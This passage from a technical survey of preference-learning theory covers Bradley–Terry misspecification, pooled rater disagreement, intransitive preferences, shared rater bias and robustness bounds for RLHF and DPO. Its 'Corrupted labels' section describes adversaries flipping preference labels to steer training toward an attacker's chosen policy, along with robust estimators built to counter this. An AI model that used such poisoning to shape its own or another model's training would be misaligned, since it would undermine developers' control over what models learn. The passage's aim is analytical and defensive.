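Xiong and Singh leave learning $p$ from feedback to future work and point to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024). That paper studies whether a policymaker's way of combining people's utilities can be learned from past decisions. The data for each decision are every affected person's utility and either the policymaker's rating of the outcome or the policymaker's choice between two outcomes. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that for rules of the form above, the number of decisions needed grows only polynomially with the number of people, even if the policymaker's judgements are noisy.

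If the weights on people are known, very few decisions are enough to learn $p$. The value of an unequal outcome increases with $p$, so one exact rating of such an outcome determines $p$. A choice between two outcomes only narrows the range of possible values. For example, a policymaker who weighs two people equally and prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1) must have a $p$ below ½.

A counting argument gives a number of choices that is enough to predict new ones. With $d$ people, the comparison between two fixed outcomes can change direction at most $2d-2$ times as $p$ varies, because a sum of $2d$ exponentials has at most $2d-1$ zeros and one of them is always at $p=0$. $N$ pairs of outcomes therefore divide the possible values of $p$ into at most $N(2d-2)+1$ intervals, within each of which the answers stay the same. All $2^N$ patterns of answers can occur only if $N$ is at most of order $\log d$. For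 100 people, this makes the VC dimension about 11, and by the formula for error-free labels, about 700 choices are enough to predict 95% of new ones, ignoring constant factors. If the weights are also unknown, a similar argument gives a VC dimension of order $d\log d$.

These bounds apply to predictions about decisions like the past ones. If everyone fared about equally well in all the past decisions, every $p$ predicts nearly the same choices, and we cannot learn from the data how the policymaker would treat a very unequal outcome. The analysis also assumes that the utilities are known and on a common scale.

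### Pooling the answers of people who disagree

Most preference datasets pool the answers of many raters and fit one reward function to all of them. Suppose that 70% of raters favour response A by 1 unit and 30% favour B by 4 units, and that each rater follows Bradley–Terry. The average value favours B:

$$0.7\times1-0.3\times4=-0.5 .$$

But A wins more of the pooled comparisons:

$$0.7\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}+0.3\times\frac1{1+e^{4}}\approx0.512+0.005=51.7\% .$$

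With unlimited data, the pooled fit therefore puts A ahead by 0.07. B's supporters already choose B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change their answers. Even if they favoured B by 1,000 units, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

With more than two responses, the pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, which is the probability that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues prove this for DPO, building on earlier work, and note that it extends to RLHF. This holds because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the fitted score, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

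Borda count can favour a compromise that few people strongly like. In one of their examples, a third of users value long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another third at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so Borda count ranks them first.

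The ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example, half of the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. On average, the second response is worth more than the first, 5 against 4.5. If the first two appear equally often, the pooled fit also ranks the second above the first as long as the third makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses. Above that share, it ranks the first above the second.

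Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated values for each political group from the answers. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, while the average ranked "not at all likely" first. Moderately changing how often each alternative appeared also changed the Borda count winner.

### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

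No other analysis of the pooled comparisons can solve this problem, because populations with different averages can produce the same answers. The table shows four populations comparing A with B.

| Population | A wins | Average value of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% favour A by 1, 30% favour B by 4 | 51.7% | −0.5 |
| Everyone favours A by 0.07 | 51.7% | +0.07 |
| 7% favour A by 10, 3% favour B by 40, 90% indifferent | 52.0% | −0.5 |
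| 0.7% favour A by 100, 0.3% favour B by 400, 99% indifferent | 50.2% | −0.5 |

The first two populations produce the same pooled data but have different best responses. The last two illustrate the proof by Shirali and colleagues, who multiply everyone's values by a large number and add indifferent people in proportion. This leaves the average unchanged but brings every comparison closer to a coin toss. An algorithm that could find the response with the highest average value from anonymous data would therefore have to find it from comparisons that are nearly coin tosses, whatever the true ranking was. This impossibility result holds for any continuous model of how value differences affect choices, with at least two responses and two types of user.

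The average also depends on a questionable unit, because under Bradley–Terry careful raters appear to have stronger preferences than careless raters who care equally. In the example, the 30% may favour B by 4 units because B matters a lot to them or because they read the responses closely. Knowing who gave each answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Collecting answers in a shared unit could help, as Whitfill and Slocum did with amounts of money.

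### What annotator information restores

If each comparison records the rater's group, developers can fit a separate model to each group and average the results. In the 70/30 example, they could use 1,000 comparisons to estimate the average gap of −0.5 with a standard error of roughly 0.14, which is small enough to identify B as the better response. Shirali and colleagues note that separate reward models use the data efficiently but require a lot of compute and storage.

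If the groups are unknown, it helps to know which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers by the same rater, which estimates how much the probability of choosing A varies between people. From this they estimate the variance $V$ of the value gap between A and B, and correct the predicted win rate:

$$P(\text{A wins})\approx s(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,s''(\bar\Delta)\,V,$$

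where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $s$ is the logistic function. They prove that standard estimators cannot learn $V$ from anonymous answers.

This approximation works best when people differ only slightly, and it fails in the 70/30 example. The true variance is 5.25, but the method's formula gives 1.9, because choice probabilities barely change once a preference is strong. Matching the observed win rate then gives a gap of either 0.12 in favour of A or 2.0 in favour of B, while the true gap is 0.5 in favour of B. Underestimating the variance may also explain why a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better in Shirali and colleagues' experiments.

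The richest data contain an answer from every type of user on every pair. If the types are equally common, DPO can then learn the policy with the best average reward, but only by using the pairs on which all types agree. Given that all $K$ types agree, the probability that they chose A is $s(K\bar\Delta)$, which depends only on the average gap. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every training loss that reaches the right policy directly has to ignore all the disagreements. (The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy.)

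This can waste nearly all the data. Suppose there are ten types, of which seven favour A by 1 and three favour B by 4. When all ten agree, they choose B, the better response, 99.3% of the time. But they all agree on only about one pair in 10,000. Separate reward models would use all the answers.

### Several priorities within one person

Even a single person may not have one fixed set of weights. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as holding several priorities, each of which ranks entire decision rules. For example, someone thinking about how an automated vehicle should act in an unavoidable crash might want it to save as many people as possible, protect family members, and avoid harming one social group more than others.

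That last priority depends on how the rule behaves across many cases, so comparisons within a single case may not reveal it. For example, suppose a rule awards each scholarship to one of two equally qualified applicants, one from the north and one from the south. A person wants each region to receive about half of the scholarships, but is indifferent in any single case and picks either applicant equally often. The fitted model then gives region no weight, and a rule that always chooses the north scores as well as a balanced one. Flanigan and Si prove that the priorities that depend most strongly on other cases cannot be detected from such comparisons, even if the learner knows they might exist.

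Forced choices also don't distinguish conflict from indifference. A person may be unable to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, and may not care whether a trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they answer both questions at random, Bradley–Terry assigns equal values to the two options in each pair. Flanigan and Si show that their model becomes Bradley–Terry when each case can be judged separately and all the priorities reduce to a single difference in scores.

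In simulations where each priority concerned one known feature, conflict between priorities made the learned model less accurate when simulated people resolved their indecision in ways the learner did not expect, such as always following one priority. The loss of accuracy was large on some measures and slight on others. Letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. A report of conflict shows that strong priorities point in opposite directions, which a forced choice would hide.

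Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities, in text or through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. The comparisons would still help show how much each priority counts, but would no longer have to reveal which priorities exist. In the scholarship example, one sentence about regional balance would provide information that no number of single-case comparisons could.

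## What is learned when the comparison model is wrong

The guarantees for the MLE assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with values linear in known features. If no weight vector reproduces the answers, there is no $w^\star$ for the estimate to approach. The estimate still converges as data accumulate, so the harm depends on what it converges to.

### What comparison data encode

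Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. Each record contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. For one prompt, let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a record shows $a$ winning against $b$. The data then determine

$$\omega(a\succ b)=\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a,b)+P(b,a)},$$

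the probability that $a$ wins when people compare $a$ with $b$. Pukdee and colleagues call this the conditional preference distribution. It is defined only for pairs that occur in the data.

Scores can represent this distribution exactly if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(a,b)}{P(b,a)}=\frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

for every compared pair. The score is then $\log h$. The condition means that log-odds add up: the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ plus those of $b$ over $c$ must equal those of $a$ over $c$. If $a$ beats $b$ with probability $p$ and $b$ beats $c$ with probability $q$, the model therefore leaves only one possible value for the third pair, which *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) writes in a form equivalent to

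$$P(a\succ c)=\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)} .$$

The condition always holds when winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then $\log\big(p_+(a)/p_-(a)\big)$. A developer gets such data by labeling every output of a strong model as the winner and every output of a weak model as the loser. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, but the scores measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given output, which may not be what people care about.

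If the developer instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign that the model is wrong. The model can still be right, because the exact condition concerns only the ratios, which can have the right form without independence.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Let $m_{ab}$ be the share of comparisons that are between $a$ and $b$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus

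$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} m_{ab}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(a\succ b)\,\big\|\,s(r_a-r_b)\big),$$

where each KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions. With enough data, fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, weighted by how often people compared each pair. If scores can represent the preferences, the weights don't matter and the fit is exact on every compared pair. Otherwise, a change in how often each pair appears changes the fitted scores, even if nobody's answer to any question changes.

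For linear scores, the earlier proof of the MLE bound also shows how quickly this happens. Let $w^\circ$ be the weight vector with the lowest expected loss on the compared pairs. Individual prediction errors at $w^\circ$ can have nonzero means, but these cancel in the gradient because $w^\circ$ minimizes the expected loss. The gradient still concentrates and the curvature is the same, so $\|\hat w-w^\circ\|_\Sigma$ satisfies the original bound. The estimate therefore converges to $w^\circ$ at the usual rate, and the confidence set used for pessimism shrinks around $w^\circ$ too.

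### A cycle of three responses

Suppose that response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. The fitted scores are then all equal, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

If people never compare A with C, the model fits both observed pairs exactly, with a gap of $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$ for each. The two gaps add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

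| Share of comparisons between A and C | Fitted: A beats B, and B beats C | Fitted: A beats C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 84% | A, B, C |
| 10% | 61% | 71% | A, B, C |
| one third | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 60% | 44% | 39% | C, B, A |
| True probabilities | 70% | 30% | none |

More comparisons of the same two observed pairs do not help. They only narrow the 95% confidence interval for A against C, from about 82–87% with 1,000 comparisons per pair to 84–85% with 10,000. A test of fit would not detect the problem, because the model fits the observed pairs perfectly. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that without transitivity, a model that gives each pair its own probability has no basis for predicting pairs that nobody compared. The only remedy is to ask some people to compare A with C.

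Pukdee and colleagues tested the same effect in a simulation with 16 responses. They started with preferences that follow Bradley–Terry and shifted the win probabilities around cycles of three responses. This changes the probabilities for individual pairs but not each response's total wins. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the same target in both cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the errors were 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the cyclic ones. But the predicted probabilities were less accurate for the cyclic preferences, with an average error of 6.6 percentage points compared with 2.8 for the original ones.

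Preferences can also violate the model without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. The order is clear, but given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 84% of the time. If each pair is sampled equally often, the fitted model ranks the three items correctly but predicts 64% for the first two pairs and 76% for the third.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the size of the violation. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of responses, from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$. Differences of scores always cancel around a triangle, so this sum is zero for essentially all triangles exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. Its average square over random triples is the triangle-curl $I$. If the true and fitted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$,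 and the score family is rich enough, the lowest achievable excess loss lies between

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,I\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{24}\,I .$$

Excess loss is the amount by which the average log loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. For the 70% cycle with responses drawn uniformly, $I$ is 1.44, and the actual excess loss of 0.055 lies between the two bounds of about 0.022 and 0.060. A larger network cannot reduce this excess loss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also includes a separate term for this kind of misfit in its guarantees for preference learning.

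### Margin and connectivity

When the score family does contain the true scores, Pukdee and colleagues bound the error for any bounded family, including neural networks. Let $Q$ be the distribution of responses on which the scores will be tested. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared error in the score gaps between pairs drawn from $Q$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}\,\gamma}\left(R_n+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

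Here $R_n$ measures how well the family can fit random labels, $\gamma$ is the curvature constant from the MLE bound, and $M=\log(1+e^{2B})$ for scores between $-B$ and $B$. The bound on the squared error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, more slowly than the $1/n$ rate in the linear bound.

The connectivity $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is the lowest ratio, over pairs of score functions in the family, of their disagreement on the training comparisons to their disagreement under $Q$. When it is low, two functions can nearly agree on the training data and still rank the test responses differently. If each item has its own score, connectivity is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian. For linear scores, it is an eigenvalue that measures coverage.

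The margin of a pair is the true gap between its two responses. A pair is in the right order whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than its margin. Suppose that 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error of the estimated gaps is 0.01. By Markov's inequality, at most $0.01/0.5^2=4\%$ of pairs have an error of 0.5 or more, so at least 86% are in the right order.

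In simulations, spreading the true scores evenly without changing their order raised accuracy considerably when data were scarce. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to maximize connectivity helped only when the gaps between true scores were large enough to learn.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on comparisons from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, and used another reward model to determine the correct answers.

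| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, although their margins were larger than SHP's. Four datasets are weak evidence, and the connectivity values are hard to interpret because connectivity is by definition 1 when the training and test comparisons have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is 0.0009.

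### Learning preferences without scores

When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so a method that allows cycles also needs a different objective. One choice is the win rate against a fixed opponent, usually the reference policy. Wei and colleagues use it in PD-IPO, their variant with a relative cost constraint, and bound the loss and the constraint violation without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

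*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) also bounds the shortfall in win rate without this assumption. Its method uses estimates of the preference probabilities and the reference policy, and tolerates errors in either if the other is accurate.

The best policy then depends on the reference policy it is compared with. In the cycle, A is the best answer against a reference policy that always gives B, while B is the best answer against one that always gives C.

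*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) avoids this by treating alignment as a game between two policies, each with a KL penalty for deviating from the reference policy. Its algorithm fits a function of two responses, which can represent a cycle, and then computes the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, so does the equilibrium policy for the 70% cycle. That policy wins half the time against any response, whereas a policy that always gives one response loses 70% of the time to another.

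The most either side could gain by deviating provably falls as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier work. This result assumes that the fitted family contains the true preference function and that the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. The cycle data without A–C comparisons fail this coverage condition, so dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption does not make up for the missing comparisons.

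Other papers keep the scores but estimate them differently. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic component to the usual score differences and proves that both parts are identifiable under stated constraints. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) first estimates every pair's log-odds, then fits scores to them by least squares, giving each pair equal weight. This method would give A, B and C equal scores at every positive share of A–C comparisons in the table.

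### Nonlinear values and omitted features

A linear model can fail even if people's choices follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose an answer with detail $x$ has value $x(6-x)/9$, which peaks at $x=3$, and the comparisons only contain answers with $x$ between 0 and 3. In that range the more detailed answer is more likely to win, so the fitted weight on detail is positive. An optimizer that can raise $x$ to 6 will do so, and the true value will fall from 1 at $x=3$ to 0 at $x=6$.

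Omitting a feature has a similar effect. Suppose that people value an answer at twice its accuracy minus half its length, and that in the data each extra unit of length comes with an extra half unit of accuracy on average. A model fitted on length alone gives length a positive weight, because an extra unit is worth $2\times0.5-0.5=0.5$ on average. If optimizing against this model then makes answers longer without making them more accurate, each added unit lowers their true value by 0.5.

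In both examples, the step that converts parameter error into value error fails because it requires the true value to equal $w^\star\cdot v$. If the true value is $w^\circ\cdot v$ plus a remainder, the bound on the loss must also include the remainders at the best option and at the chosen one. These remainders do not shrink as $n$ grows, and they can be large at an option unlike those in the data even when the average fit is good.

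Pukdee and colleagues extend their finite-sample bound to a score family that doesn't contain the true scores. The bound has two extra terms that do not shrink with more data. One is the mean squared difference between the true score gaps and those of the best fit in the family. The other is the squared error of the best fit's choice probabilities, divided by $\lambda_{\text{conn}}\gamma^2$. For linear scores the second term is unnecessary, because the first-order condition at the best fit eliminates the step that produces it. The bound still applies only to an average over a fixed test distribution, and the optimizer may move outside that distribution.

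Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss into two parts. The first comes from responses that people distinguish but that have identical features in the model, and the second comes from preferences that no score based on those features can fit. Adding features reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing cycles in the preferences.

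One example is a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. A model with one feature cannot tell two of the responses apart, but adding a second feature lets it distinguish all three. The lowest achievable excess loss is 0.038 in both cases, but the second feature moves all of it from the first part to the second.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest features can be worse than an intermediate set. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The decomposition alone can't explain this if the score can be any function of the features, because the larger set then allows every reward that the smaller one does, and the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. The higher loss with more features must come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the score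 function.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters favour long answers more than they would on reflection, and this adds $b\cdot v$ to the value of every option. Their choices then follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with weights $w^\star+b$, so the MLE converges to $w^\star+b$ and tests of fit can't detect the error $b$. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. The proof of the MLE bound no longer holds for $w^\star$, because the prediction errors at $w^\star$ don't have mean zero.

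The comparisons alone cannot separate $w^\star$ from $b$, so correcting the bias requires outside information. If experts can supply pairs of equal true value that differ in the relevant features, the raters' answers to those pairs depend only on $b$. For example, if the bias adds 0.9 to the longer answer's score, raters prefer that answer in 71% of such pairs instead of 50%. Logistic regression on these pairs estimates $b$, and the designer can subtract this estimate from the main one. The MLE bound applies to both estimates, and the error of the corrected estimate is at most the sum of their errors, provided the bias is the same on both sets of pairs.

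### Corrupted labels

Some labels may be wrong because of an attack or a fault in data collection. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) assume that an adversary can inspect the whole dataset and then change up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels. This assumption also covers systematic rater error if $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that the error changes.

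The changed labels shift the gradient at $w^\star$. For any direction $u$ with $\|u\|_\Sigma=1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\,\text{changed}}|u\cdot x_i|\;\le\;\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(u\cdot x_i)^2}=\sqrt\alpha .$$

Dividing by the curvature as before adds a term of $2\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$ to the error bound, and this term does not shrink as $n$ grows. With $\alpha=1\%$ and values between −1 and 1, it is about 1.9, which is close to 2, the largest possible difference between two values.

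Without further assumptions, no estimator can improve on the order $\sqrt\alpha$ in this norm. If only a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons test some direction, the adversary can replace all of their labels with coin tosses, and the data then contain no information about that direction.

Good coverage limits the damage from such attacks. If the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance is at least $\xi$, Zhou and colleagues bound the remaining Euclidean error in the weights by a constant times $\alpha/(\gamma\xi)$. However, this eigenvalue is at most of order $1/d$, so the bound can be large.

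Both bounds carry over to the final policy. For pessimistic RLHF, the remaining loss is of order $\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the corrupted share, compared with $\alpha^{1/4}$ in earlier work, and the data only have to cover the policy used for comparison. For DPO, the data have to cover every policy in the family. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also obtains a square-root dependence on the corrupted share, for equilibria among several agents.

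Random flips are much easier to repair if their rate $\rho$ is known. A response that truly wins with probability $p$ appears to win with probability $\rho+(1-2\rho)p$. Replacing each label $y$ with

$$\frac{y-\rho}{1-2\rho}$$

makes its average correct again, and the error returns to the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, multiplied by $1/(1-2\rho)$. With 20% flips, this takes 2.8 times as many comparisons. Zhou and colleagues obtain this rate for DPO too, where the previous bound fell as $n^{-1/4}$.

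The correction requires the designer to know the flip rate. If the true rate is 10% but the designer assumes 20%, a response that truly wins 90% of the time wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and the correction turns this into an impossible 103%.

According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), recent attacks flip a small, carefully chosen set of labels to steer training toward a policy the attacker wants. The paper proposes versions of DPO designed to resist an attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels.

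### Neural reward models

The linear proof relies on a convex loss and fixed features, and neither holds when training a whole network. Because the features change during training, no fixed matrix $\Sigma$ describes what the data cover.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the linearity assumption by requiring only that the true reward is smooth. They prove that the mean squared error of the fitted reward falls as

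$$n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of inputs. With $\beta=1$ and $d=10$, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of responses, a well-connected comparison graph, a correct comparison model and training that finds the network with the highest likelihood.

They convert this into a bound on the loss from always choosing the highest-scoring response. Without further assumptions, the bound is the cube root of the mean squared error. The argument behind the 2ε lemma gives a square root, which is better when the error is small. Their bound improves on the square root only if near-ties between the best response and its rivals are rare enough. In the extreme case, where the gap between the best response and its rivals never falls below a fixed minimum, the bound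 is of the same order as the mean squared error.

In simulations with ten inputs and two responses, the loss first fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a wide range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. Making more of the labels ambiguous increased the loss.

Wills and colleagues allow the comparison model to be wrong as well. For networks with bounded scores, they bound the excess loss by the sum of a term for the network's limited size, the triangle-curl term $I/24$, a term for limited data and, if training doesn't reach the best fit, the remaining gap. With many inputs, the size term shrinks very slowly as the network grows. For 768 inputs and $\beta=1$, dividing it by ten requires multiplying the product of depth and width by about $10^{192}$. The bound could be useful only if the reward effectively depends on far fewer dimensions.

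A low excess loss is also a poor measure of a DPO-trained model's quality. Wills and colleagues use it to bound how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. With an excess loss of 0.02, this rate can still be up to 20 percentage points below the best possible. Both responses can also become less likely even as the preferred one gains relative to the other, which leaves more probability for responses that nobody compared.

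DPO can fail even when the answers follow Bradley–Terry and the data are unlimited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three responses and a policy family too small to represent the true reward. In this example, DPO lowers the expected reward below the starting policy's, whereas learning an accurate reward and then optimizing the policy for it would raise the expected reward. If people compare the first two responses far more often than the other pairs, DPO raises the expected reward instead. As in the cycle, the result depends on how often people compare each pair.
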